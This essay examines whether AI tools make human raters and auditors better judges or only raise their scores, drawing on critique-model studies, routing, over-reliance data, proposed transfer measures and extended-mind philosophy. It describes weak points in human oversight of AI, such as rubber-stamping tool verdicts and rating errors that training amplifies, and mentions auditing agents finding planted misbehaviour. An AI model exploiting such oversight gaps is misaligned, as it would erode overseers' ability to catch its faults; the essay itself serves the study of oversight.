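# Does AI Assistance Improve Human Raters and Auditors, or Only Their Results?

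## What raters and auditors do, and how AI tools help them

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge what those systems produce. These people include raters, who score or label outputs one at a time, and auditors, who search a system for failures and report the ones they find. "Evaluator" here means either one. Evaluators increasingly work with AI tools that look up evidence, point out errors, propose a verdict or write the first draft of a report. As long as a person still gives the verdict, this counts as assistance rather than replacement.

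### Two jobs

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind in which raters mark individual sentences from chatbot replies as accurate or inaccurate. The rater reads the user's question and the whole reply, searches the web, and passes the sentence only if every factual claim in it holds up. The paper gives a representative sentence from a reply about why some lakes are green: "These elements [phosphorus and nitrogen] act as fertilizers for algae." That sentence is easy to check. A sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C takes longer, because the rater has to find out how much vitamin C an adult needs and how much strawberries contain, and then decide whether that makes them a "good" source.

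An auditor has to come up with the test cases, rather than being given a sentence to check. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had auditors test a shopping chatbot, which recommends products in conversation. The auditor invents a shopper, say one whose mother can no longer afford her medication, and asks the chatbot which supplements the mother could take instead to control her blood sugar. If the chatbot recommends a herbal product and makes medical claims for it, the auditor has to decide whether that reply is a failure, what type (unsafe advice, an invented fact, unwarranted certainty), how serious it is, and whether to question the chatbot further. The auditor then writes a report, which the people responsible for the chatbot use to decide what to fix.

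Raters and auditors can both misjudge a case in front of them, but an auditor can also miss a failure by never asking the question that would have exposed it.

### What the verdicts are for

Developers use ratings to train AI models as well as to test them. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect several outputs for the same request and have people rate them. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, followed these steps at OpenAI to train a model that criticises computer code, and they warn about the effects of systematically wrong ratings. Training pushes the model towards whatever raters approve of, so if raters regularly overlook one kind of error,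 the finished model may produce more of it, whereas in a test the same oversight would only inflate the model's score.

Researchers measure raters' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with reference labels, or "gold" labels, which are verdicts the researchers treat as correct. Jain and colleagues had three people with special training in fact-checking judge each sentence, and took the majority verdict. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the gold labels, so it is only as reliable as they are. Researchers can also plant errors, as McAleese and colleagues did when they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe them. This gave the team at least one known fault per program, but the contractors occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful than their own "gold" one. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) points out that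 people refine their standards as they label, so purely manual benchmarks tend to contain many errors. Auditing is even harder to score, because unless someone has planted the failures, there is no complete list of them, and researchers can't count the ones auditors missed.

Evaluators need help mainly because the outputs have become hard to check. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues asked to review code had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but some still lacked the necessary knowledge of particular code libraries. The research field that works on this problem is called scalable oversight. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said its aim is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

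Using AI for this purpose seems circular, since the evaluator must now judge the tool's output as well as the original. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption that is meant to address this problem, which is that checking the help is easier than doing the original evaluation. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. When the assumption fails, for instance because the rater cannot verify an obscure claim made by the tool, the help may not improve the rater's position.

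Park and colleagues note that no fixed group of auditors can cover the unlimited range of things a user might type, and that most organisations lack expert testers. Auditors can also find it distressing to make up harmful scenarios and read the results.

### The forms of assistance

Tools differ in how much of the evaluator's job they do, from returning a page of search results to producing a finished report that the evaluator only has to approve.

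| Form of assistance | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Links and short extracts | Picks out what matters, weighs it, decides |
| Selected quotations | Relevant passages, word for word, with sources | Weighs them, decides |
| Critique | Comments on specific faults in the output | Checks each comment, looks for other faults, decides |
| Reasoning | The output split into claims, with an argument about each | Checks the arguments, decides |
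| Verdict | "Accurate" or "inaccurate" | Agrees or disagrees |
| Confidence score | A figure for how likely the verdict is to be right | Decides how much weight to give the verdict |
| Two opposed cases | One argument for each possible verdict | Compares them, decides |
| Subtasks done by the AI | A finished part of the job, such as a list of suspect passages | Does the rest |
| Suggested tests | Questions to put to the system under audit | Uses, edits or ignores them |
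| Drafted report | A full write-up, with failure type and severity | Corrects and submits it |

The order is rough. Two opposed cases contain more AI text than a bare verdict, but may well push the evaluator less because they support opposite conclusions. A suggested test contains no verdict, yet it can steer an audit more than a verdict would because it influences which failures are found. Critiques are also hard to place. They don't specify a score, but a list of faults suggests a low one. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people rating model-written summaries gave them an average of 5.6 out of 7 without help and 4.9 when they saw the model's critiques.

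The timing of assistance matters as well as its content. Answer-first assistance shows the tool's verdict before the evaluator has formed one. Evidence-first assistance shows sources or facts and lets the evaluator reach a judgement before seeing any verdict. The same fact-checking program can work either way, depending on which parts of its output the designers display. Jain and colleagues compared forms of help by varying which parts were displayed.

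Designers of an audit can choose a different level of AI help for each stage. Park and colleagues sorted the stages into automated, augmented and reserved. In the automated stage, software grouped finished reports by type of failure, and no person reviewed each result. In the augmented stages, the software proposed questions, flagged possible failures and drafted the report, and the auditor accepted, changed or rejected each suggestion. In the reserved stages, the auditor read the chatbot's replies and decided what to do next without AI help. Park and colleagues based this division on earlier research and fifteen consultation sessions with practitioners, and they say other divisions are possible.

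### Routing

Routing is another way to combine people and AI, but it doesn't involve assistance. It sends each case to either an AI or a human, usually according to the AI's confidence. Jain and colleagues, who call this hybridization, had their fact-checking model judge every sentence fifty times. After discarding badly formatted attempts, they used the majority verdict as the AI's rating and the share of attempts that agreed with it as the confidence score. If the score was above a chosen threshold, the AI's rating stood. Otherwise, human raters decided.

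An invented example shows why sending humans only the sentences the AI is unsure about can work. Suppose an AI rates 1,000 sentences. It is right on 95% of the 800 it is confident about and 60% of the 200 it is unsure about, for a total of 880 correct ratings. Human raters are right 75% of the time on both groups, so they would get 750 correct. If humans rate only the 200 uncertain sentences, the total is 760 plus 150, or 910, which is more than either gets alone. Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with accuracy rising from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% with routing to unassisted raters.

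Raters in the invented example are right 75% of the time both at the start and at the end. The gain comes entirely from deciding who handles which sentence. Routing can even make raters look worse if they receive the hard sentences. When an organisation reports better verdicts from "human–AI collaboration", the improvement may therefore come from how the work was divided rather than from better human judgement.

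*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a statistical method related to routing. AI models rate every case, and people rate a sample weighted toward the types of case where the AI ratings poorly predict human ratings. Researchers can use the design to calculate how many human ratings a study needs to reach a given statistical power. The method reduces the human effort needed, again without requiring any change in raters' judgement.

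### Trusting the tool too much or too little

Unlike routing, assistance works through the evaluator, who can use it badly. Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. For example, a rater over-relies if they were about to mark a false sentence "inaccurate" but change their answer because the tool's verdict is "accurate". Under-reliance means not using the tool's help when it is right.

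An average can hide both over-reliance and under-reliance. If a tool is right four times in five, and it raises raters' accuracy by ten percentage points where it is right and lowers it by ten where it is wrong, overall accuracy rises by six points and the experiment looks like a success. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind says that researchers have to look separately at the cases the tool got right and the cases it got wrong. Jain and colleagues do so, but they use different standards for the two problems. They count over-reliance only where raters do worse with the tool than without it, whereas they count every mistake a rater makes when the tool's verdict is correct as under-reliance. Raters would need a perfect score on those cases to show no under-reliance, so some is almost certain to turn up.

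Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone, so beating the unaided human is not enough. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, calls complementarity "synergy" and uses "augmentation" for doing better than the human alone. On average, the experiments showed augmentation but not synergy.

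Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Combinations in which people and AI divided the work, for example by subtask, tended to do better on both comparisons, though the researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments and not as proof of cause. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only thirty papers by hand at each stage. The averages describe performance with the AI present and, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, do not establish what happens to people's skills over time.

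### From critique tools to current practice

Several earlier proposals suggested using AI to help human evaluators, but critique tools for raters go back to 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained language models to point out flaws in summaries and showed the critiques to people who were also looking for flaws. People found about 50% more flaws with this help. To check that the extra flaws were real and not merely plausible, the team also used summaries that people had written to contain a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. People found 45% of these flaws with assistance and 27% without. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues extended the approach to computer code with a model called CriticGPT.

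Practice has moved on since. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. Its successor can read a whole code repository and run programs, and it reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI. The team deliberately lets it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. In their reckoning, a comment is worth showing according to this sum:

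P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Every review comment, right or wrong, takes some of a person's attention. Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

Auditing has moved in the same direction. Anthropic's July 2026 assessment of the model Claude Opus 5 reports scores from an "automated behavioral audit". Automated audits can still require human work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers describe an AI agent that found seven of ten undesirable behaviours they had planted in models. To do so, the agent produced many transcripts of possibly worrying conversations, which a human had to review. A person in such an audit spends less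 time searching for problems and more time reviewing what the agent produces.

In one common arrangement, the AI proposes a verdict and a human rater corrects it. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation* warns of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which raters under time pressure tend to believe the AI instead of checking it. It recommends instead that experts write down what information a good answer must contain, and that the AI be used only to look for that information.

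All these arrangements could produce better verdicts, and some have been shown to. It is harder to tell from the results whether the evaluators themselves improve. In the 2022 experiments, people submitted better work with assistance, but most of the critiques they submitted were the model's own, adopted by clicking a button, and they edited only 15.3% of those any further.

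## Better verdicts and better evaluators: how to tell them apart

An organisation that gives its evaluators an AI tool may get more accurate verdicts, or the same verdicts sooner. The evaluators themselves may also judge better while they have the tool, or keep judging better once they no longer have it. A tool can produce several of these four gains at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

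### Four gains, one at a time

A hypothetical rater, working alone, spends ten minutes on each sentence and judges 75% of them correctly. Her employer gives her a tool whose verdicts are right 88% of the time. She still reads each sentence for ten minutes, then always submits the tool's verdict. Her accuracy rises to 88%, but none of the increase comes from her own judgement. When the tool is wrong, she is wrong too, even on sentences she would have judged correctly alone.

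Suppose the employer instead gives her a tool that only opens the web pages she would have found anyway. She reads the same evidence and reaches the same verdicts, and the only change is that she finishes sooner, in six minutes.

Another tool sets the relevant quotations side by side, which helps her notice contradictions she used to miss. She takes just as long as before, and she goes back to missing them whenever the tool is down. Her employer uses the majority verdict of three raters, and the other two always agree with each other, so her better performance with the tool doesn't change the final verdicts or benefit the organisation.

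Finally, suppose a tool explains her mistakes only after she has submitted the day's batch. Her verdicts that day are no more accurate and no quicker. A month later, without the tool, she gets 80% of new sentences right.

In real experiments, it is hard to tell whether a tool has improved only the verdicts or also how well the rater judges when using it, because either would raise accuracy while the tool is present. Knowing the tool's score by itself helps. If the rater and the tool together score 88%, and the tool alone scores 88% with the same mistakes, the rater has probably added nothing. If she does better than she did unaided on sentences where the tool gives a wrong verdict or none, the tool has improved her judging and not just replaced it. Supporters and critics of the extended mind thesis (the view that a tool closely coupled to a person can be part of that person's mind) disagree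 about whether an ability she has only with the tool is really hers.

### Effects with a technology and effects of it

Educational psychologists made a similar distinction decades before chatbots. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, separated what people achieve in partnership with a computer from the "durable and generalizable cognitive residues" that the partnership may leave behind. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, developed this distinction between effects *with* a technology, which occur while people use it, and effects *of* a technology, which are the later benefits when they work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a pianist, who may keep better time while a metronome is ticking, or may play better afterwards because they practised with one.

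The invented rater's first three gains are all effects with a tool. Only her better performance a month later is an effect of one.

Salomon and colleagues argue that both kinds of effect depend on a person's "mindful engagement" with the machine. That is plausible for what people retain afterwards but less convincing for accuracy during use, at least with current tools, since a rater who copies a verdict from a system more accurate than she is will score higher without engaging at all. They also ask whether ability belongs to the individual or to the person and machine together. One view they offer emphasises the pair's improved performance, and the other what the person retains, which is what educators mostly care about. An employer who needs correct labels quickly might reasonably take the first view, while one who needs people able to overrule the tool has reason to care about the second.

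### Two differences in accuracy

To apply this distinction to raters, researchers need to say exactly what they will compare. Christoph Trattner, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, proposes two measures for people who check claims with AI in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Both are differences in expected accuracy.

The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is the difference that earlier practice makes to later performance without the AI:

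ETE(c, k; τ, d, b, q) = E[Y(c, q; τ, b)] − E[Y(k, q; τ, b)]

- Y is 1 if a person judges a claim correctly in the later test and 0 if they do not.
- E means the average over the people and the claims that the researchers want to draw conclusions about, so E[Y] is expected accuracy.
- c is the kind of practice under study, such as practice with an AI tool, and k is the kind of practice they compare it with.
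- τ (tau) is the delay between practice and test.
- d is the "transfer distance", meaning how far the test claims differ from those in practice. It determines which claims go into the average.
- b describes the help other than AI that people may use in the test, such as web search.
- q covers any tests and feedback that people receive along the way.

The two halves of the formula differ only in the kind of practice. Someone who has done one kind can't then start the other unpracticed, so researchers randomly assign each person to one kind and compare the groups' averages.

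The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is the difference between performance now with the tool and performance now without it:

TRC(c; π, b) = E[Y(c, H, 1; b)] − E[Y(c, H, 0; b)]

Y is again 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for an incorrect one, but the claims now come from a short test soon after practice, which Trattner calls a probe. The 1 in the first bracket means the person has the tool for that claim, and the 0 in the second means they do not. H is everything the person has been through by then, including earlier claims in the same probe. π (pi) is the rule the researchers use to decide who gets the tool on which claim, and the average covers the histories that this rule produces. As before, c is the kind of practice and b is the other help allowed.

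Trattner admits that the word "cost" is misleading. A TRC of 20 points does not show that anyone has become dependent on the tool or has lost a skill, because a rater who never had the skill would also show a large TRC with any good tool. The 20 points could be the difference between 90% with the tool and 70% without it, or between 70% and 50%, so he asks researchers to report both scores along with the difference. TRC also does not separate copying from thinking, because a rater who adopts a good verdict raises TRC as much as one who reasons well from good evidence.

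ETE compares two groups, so it does not show whether anyone improved on their own earlier performance. Suppose two groups of raters both start at 75%, and after some months the group that practised with AI scores 70% and the other scores 65%. ETE is then plus 5 points, even though both groups got worse. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses a measure that would show this decline. It defines ΔK as a person's unassisted capability after a period of use minus their unassisted capability before it, and keeps ΔK separate from Y, the immediate output. Researchers need two equally difficult tests to measure ΔK, because an easier second test would raise scores without any learning.

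### What the later test needs

The test behind ETE has to use claims that people have not seen before, because otherwise it may measure memory. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a follow-up preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives an example. A sports drink is claimed to improve the performance of adults who do not exercise regularly, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement. A test that repeats this claim cannot distinguish someone who remembers the answer from someone who has learned to ask whether the trial studied the people the claim is about. Only the second person has learned something they can use on a new claim, such as a company's claim that its reading app helps adults learning a second language when the only trial was in children.

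The test also has to come after a delay, since people can remember an idea for an hour and then forget it. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days as an example, and adds that a one-week test is little evidence of effects over months. People who use such a tool at work for years would need later tests as well.

People must take the test without the AI tool or anything equivalent. If the tool is a fact-checking assistant, for example, remote studies have to check that participants aren't putting the claims to a chatbot in another browser window. A test without AI may still allow people to search the web or consult prepared evidence, or it may not. Judging a claim from memory is a different ability from judging it from sources, which is what a rater's job normally requires.

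The last requirement is a named comparison group. "The tool helped people learn" could mean that they learned more than they would have by doing nothing, or more than they would have by practising without the tool. Trattner therefore proposes assigning people at random to four kinds of practice:

- Answer-first AI, where the verdict comes first, together with an explanation.
- Evidence-first AI, where people have to commit to an initial judgement on the evidence before they see the same verdict and explanation.
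- Active practice, where people check comparable claims without AI, using the same other resources.
- No additional practice, where people spend the same amount of time on something unrelated.

Everyone takes a test at the start, which gives a little practice even to the people who get no more afterward. After the practice phase, the two AI groups take the probe, in which they are randomly given or denied the AI tool on each claim. All four groups return later for the test without AI. The probe can teach people something and so change their results on that later test. Trattner's remedy is to leave a random part of each AI group out of the probe, but this requires more participants.

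If the evidence-first group did better than the answer-first group, researchers still wouldn't know why. The evidence-first design delays the verdict, makes people commit to a judgment and usually takes more effort, and any of these could be responsible. People also don't always use a design as intended. Fan distinguishes the assistance that researchers assign from the thinking that people do with it. A person can click through an evidence-first screen without reading it, or look up the sources behind an answer-first verdict.

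### The same tool against two comparisons

Trattner uses a hypothetical example to show why the comparison matters. In the delayed test, people who practised with AI judge 70% of new claims correctly, as do people who practised without it. People with no additional practice judge 60% correctly. In the earlier probe, having the tool raises accuracy by 20 points.

Against active practice, ETE is 70 − 70 = 0. Trattner calls this combination of a clear benefit while using the tool and later performance equivalent to the comparison group's "verification on loan". People scored the extra 20 points while they had the tool, but afterwards they were no better at checking claims than people who had practised without it.

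Against no additional practice, ETE is 70 − 60 = 10 points. The same people using the same tool now show a capability gain.

Both descriptions are correct, but they answer different practical questions. A company considering the tool for raters who already check claims by hand should look at the first comparison. On these figures, its raters would lose nothing by switching, but they would gain nothing lasting. A library that wants to offer the tool to people who would otherwise never check a claim should look at the second comparison, where the tool leaves people better off. If active practice had produced 75% instead, the company would lose five points relative to manual practice, and the library's ten-point gain would be unchanged.

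In the example, the AI group learned as much as the people who practised by hand, though the phrase "on loan" could suggest that the group learned nothing.

### Reading the two results together

Trattner arranges the possible findings in a grid. Before collecting data, researchers decide how large a difference has to be to matter, and they place a result in a cell only if the data support that placement with enough certainty.

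| Effect of having the tool now (TRC) | Later accuracy below the comparison group's | Later accuracy equivalent | Later accuracy above the comparison group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool helps | Benefit now, relative penalty later | Verification on loan | Benefit now, relative capability gain later |
| No difference that matters | Relative penalty later | Equivalent now and later | Relative capability gain later |
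| Tool harms | Harm now, relative penalty later | Harm now, equivalent later | Harm now, relative capability gain later |

A tool could belong in the bottom right cell if its frequent mistakes mislead people today, but good feedback on those mistakes teaches them to check more carefully.

The middle column is the easiest to misuse. A statistically non-significant difference does not show that two groups are the same, though researchers often conclude that it does. It only means that the data are compatible with no difference, and in a small study they may be equally compatible with a large one. To show equivalence, researchers have to set a margin in advance, say five points either way, and then show that the plausible range of differences, conventionally the 90% confidence interval, lies entirely inside it. If the estimated difference is zero, an interval from −3 to +3 shows equivalence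 by this standard, but with an interval from −9 to +9 the result is unresolved and does not belong in any cell.

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested people on new claims without AI ten days after the practice session. Those who had earlier received AI verdicts scored 60.8%, and those who had only read unrelated news scored 61.4%. The researchers correctly describe the groups as statistically indistinguishable, but they report no equivalence test. A rough calculation from their test statistics gives a 90% interval for the AI group from about seven points worse than the news group to six points better. If a difference of five points matters, the study rules out neither a meaningful gain nor a meaningful loss.

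In simulations for *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner estimated that showing equivalence within two points on a test of 18 claims would take about 530 people per group, and showing it within one point would take about 2,100 per group. These numbers are only a guide, because they depend on how much the simulated people varied, but few organisations can spare that many raters for an experiment. Verification on loan will therefore be hard to establish, because it requires showing equivalence.

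### A proposal and a partial trial

Trattner's protocol is a proposal in a working paper, and he says he has not validated the labels in the grid or the thresholds between them. He adds that researchers would still have to find out whether the labels help anyone choose a better design. He also doesn't expect every tool to teach its users, since a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. He thinks what people retain matters most when they use a tool repeatedly, the task involves strategies they could learn, they are likely to face similar cases without AI, and mistakes have serious consequences.

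The protocol also fits raters better than auditors. It measures how well people judge claims they are given, whereas an auditor has to think of the questions that expose a failure. To test auditors in an equivalent way, researchers might give them an unfamiliar system with planted failures some time after they last used the tool, and count how many of the failures they find.

Trattner illustrates the difficulties with selected results from a study of health claims. The researchers randomly assigned 552 adults in the United States to answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or practice with sources alone. Each person practised on ten claims. After a median of eight days, 474 returned to judge sixteen new claims with evidence cards but no AI answer.

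In the probe, people in the answer-first group were right 88.6% of the time with the AI and 69.2% without it. In the evidence-first group, the figures were 92.1% and 64.3%. These gaps of about 19 and 28 points may not reflect TRC alone, because everyone had the AI for the first four claims and lost it for the last four. By the second half, people may have been tired, which would widen the gaps, or may have learned from the earlier claims, which would narrow them. The researchers shuffled the claims, but that does not solve this problem. They would have had to randomise when people had the AI.

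The delayed test was no more decisive. The odds of a correct judgement were about 21% lower after evidence-first practice than after answer-first practice, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38% lower to very slightly higher. The study therefore found no advantage for showing evidence first. The researchers also could not conclude that the two designs were equally good, because an equivalence test with a five-point margin was inconclusive. The designs also differed in ways other than the timing of the verdict, including how often people could revise their answers and what feedback they saw.

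The study's design left other questions unanswered. The researchers had no group without additional practice and used one fixed set of claims for each phase, so the scores cannot show whether anyone learned or lost anything in absolute terms. A finding of verification on loan would require a delayed comparison between the AI groups and the people who practised with sources alone, which the illustration does not include. Because the assistant's verdicts were always correct, the researchers also could not test whether either kind of practice prepares people to catch a tool's mistakes.

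## Whether an AI tool's ability can count as the evaluator's own

The hypothetical rater judges 88% of sentences correctly with her tool and 75% without it, and it is not obvious which score describes her ability. Philosophers have asked similar questions about notebooks and calculators since the 1990s, and some now ask them about AI.

### The man who placed AlphaGo's stones

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. A DeepMind employee sat at the board and placed the stones where the program recommended. The philosopher Sven Nyholm asks whether this man had, in effect, become able to play better than a world champion. For the sake of argument, Nyholm supposes that the man barely knew the game and did not understand the strategy behind the moves. He also imagines a version in which the man receives the recommendations through a hidden earpiece,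 so Lee Sedol might believe the man is the stronger player.

That the man would have lost quickly without AlphaGo doesn't show that he hadn't improved at all. A mathematician may be unable to solve a complex equation without pen and paper, but nobody concludes from this that she can't do mathematics.

Raters can be in the same position as the man at the board. Carol and Ruth are two invented raters. Carol's tool labels each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate", and she copies the label. Ruth's tool shows only quotations. For the sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, it finds passages with the relevant figures, and she judges from them whether the sentence is accurate. Both score 88% with their tools and 75% without them.

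Nyholm defines cognitive enhancement roughly as anything that improves people's capacity to gain knowledge, understand the world and pursue their goals in line with their values. He separates a person's basic potential for intelligence from how far they have developed it. An AI tool is unlikely to change anyone's basic potential, but someone who hands too many tasks to it may never develop theirs. Carol's score therefore doesn't show whether her own ability improved, stayed the same or developed less than it could have.

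### The argument that the tool improves the person

The case for saying that a tool can improve Carol or Ruth, and not only their results, has three premises:

1. A tool that is coupled to a person in the right way is part of that person's mind.
2. Whatever improves a person's mind, including any part of it outside the head, improves the person.
3. Some AI tools are coupled to evaluators in the right way and help them judge better.

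It follows that those tools improve the evaluators who use them.

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers argue that tools can be parts of minds. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to move it into place. If a brain implant did the same rotation, people would readily call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that rotation by button should count too, because the only remaining difference is that it happens outside the skull, and whether that matters is what's in dispute.

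Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and also goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was there even before she searched her memory. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him that memory plays for her.

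Gertler distinguishes a component about processing (her example is a calculator that someone always carries) from a more contentious one about beliefs. A fact-checking tool is closer to the calculator than to Otto's notebook, because it works on sentences the rater has never seen, whereas the notebook returns what Otto already knew.

The premise that improving an extended mind improves the person draws on work about human enhancement. Danaher, in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, distinguishes internal enhancers, such as drugs and implants that act directly on the brain, from external ones, such as apps that influence behaviour from outside. He is writing about moral behaviour, but the distinction also applies to the two raters' tools, which both seem external at first. Levy, in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended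 mind thesis*, argues that if minds extend beyond the skull, interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal. Under the "parity principle" that Levy defends, an intervention's effect on the person's thinking matters, not the means. Danaher writes that if the extended mind thesis is true, "we are always enhancing the human mind through the use of technology".

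Levy's principle concerns the ethics of changing minds, and it doesn't by itself establish that a better tool makes a person more able. Danaher, who accepts the extended mind thesis only for the sake of argument, gives reasons to hesitate before drawing that conclusion. He points out that biological memories change as people recall them and affect what people notice and plan, while a notebook entry mostly stays the same. If Ruth learns how much vitamin C an adult needs, she may later spot an implausible figure in a reply about oranges, but Carol can't apply a verdict on the strawberry sentence to oranges. Danaher also expects people who follow recommendations from opaque software to grow complacent and lose capacity with use, though he presents this as a likely effect, not as something inherent in external tools.

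### Testing the two raters

The first three rows below list the features Clark and Chalmers use to describe a "coupled system". The other four list the features that, in their view, make Otto's notebook entries count as beliefs. Clark and Chalmers do not claim that every useful object is part of its user's mind.

| Condition | Carol, who copies the verdict | Ruth, who judges from quotations |
|---|---|---|
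| Person and tool both play an active causal role | Barely, since she only passes the verdict on | Yes |
| Together they govern behaviour as thinking usually does | Doubtful, since the tool's output settles every verdict | Yes |
| Performance drops without the tool | Yes | Yes |
| The tool is a constant in the person's life | Only at work | Only at work |
| Its information is easily available | Yes | Yes |
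| The person endorses that information automatically | Yes | She trusts the wording, but not that it settles the question |
| The person consciously endorsed it in the past | No | No |

Neither rater meets the last condition, because the tool's output is new to her. Clark and Chalmers admit that this condition is debatable, since people may acquire some beliefs without consciously endorsing them.

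A drop in performance when a tool is removed is weak evidence that the tool was part of the user's mind. A restaurant's performance also drops when the chef leaves, and the chef is not part of the owner's mind. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) includes such a drop in its definition of a cognitive extender, which is an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person and aids or improves cognition in such a way that "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when it is absent. More than the positive effect is lost if the person's own ability has withered in the meantime. Oddly, on this definition a pure extender leaves no lasting improvement. If Ruth keeps some of her improvement after the tool has gone, she has to that extent internalised what it did, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold treat as a different kind of gain.

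If Carol and Ruth have a tool only at work, whether it is constant enough depends on which occasions are relevant. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real cognitive abilities are portable, so anything a person can put down is an add-on. They have some sympathy with it, but reply that reliability is what matters. Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't use her memory while she sleeps either. If a rater has her tool whenever she has sentences to rate, her coupling with it may be reliable enough. It is less reliable if her employer depends on her most when the tool is down, or if the developer replaces the model behind it with one that makes different mistakes.

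### Why automatic endorsement is a problem for evaluators

In the table, Carol meets the condition of automatic endorsement better than Ruth does, even though a careful evaluator should not accept a tool's verdict without question. Smart and Clowes describe the same conflict for information on the internet, where the extended mind thesis seems to require people to accept information uncritically, but intellectual virtue requires them to scrutinize it.

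*What 'Extended Me' Knows* (Clark, 2015) presents the conflict as a dilemma in which Otto can apparently have an extended mind or knowledge, but not both. People do not normally check whether their own memory is reliable. The more Otto thinks about whether his notebook is reliable, the less it functions like memory and the more it looks like an outside object that he has to use with care. But if he never thinks about its reliability, philosophers who connect knowledge with ability may deny that he knows what the notebook tells him.

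Clark's solution is a kind of checking that happens below awareness. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard about a man called Temp, who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer. Temp's readings are always right, but only because a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match them. In Clark's version, the helper takes Wednesdays off. A second character, Temp2, never consciously notices the pattern, but her brain comes to associate Wednesdays with bad readings, and on those days she pays the thermometer no attention. Clark argues that this is a genuine form of care about the truth. It is also compatible with an extended mind, because Temp2 never has to consciously suspect the thermometer.

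This resolves the philosophical dilemma better than the evaluator's problem. Temp2 could learn only because there were signs of when the thermometer was unreliable and her brain could somehow register the errors. Carol may enter a wrong verdict and never find out. If the tool's mistakes read just like its correct answers, she also has no sign to associate with them. Practising with an assistant that is always right, as people did in the health-claims study that Trattner describes, would give her no errors to learn from. An employer who wants raters to develop Temp2's kind of sensitivity would have to point out some of the tool's mistakes soon after the raters accept them.

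Another reply is to loosen the condition. According to Smart and Clowes, the philosopher Schwengerer keeps the idea of internet-extended knowledge by treating integration as having several dimensions. A tool that scores low on trust might then still qualify if it scores high on the others.

Ruth's way of working suggests that an evaluator could also trust some parts of a tool's output more than others. She accepts without checking that the quotations are word for word, much as someone with glasses accepts what the lenses show, and scrutinizes only what the quotations prove. This works well as long as the tool selects quotations well. Two accurate quotations can still mislead her if the tool has left out a third that contradicts them, and nothing on her screen would reveal the omission.

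### When the tool works on its own

Even supporters of the extended mind thesis doubt that it applies to all AI. Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish several relations between a person, A, and a tool, E. In an extended person, A[E], the tool is part of how one individual thinks. In a team, A + E, the two cooperate but remain separate. In a replacement, A ← E, the tool takes over. In their translation example, someone who sends off a whole novel and receives it back in another language has outsourced the work. But the program extends a translator who uses it interactively, leaves the easy passages to it, and knows enough of both languages to correct its mistakes. Together they can produce a better translation than either would alone. The tool's lack of autonomy is crucial to calling this an extension and not a collaboration.

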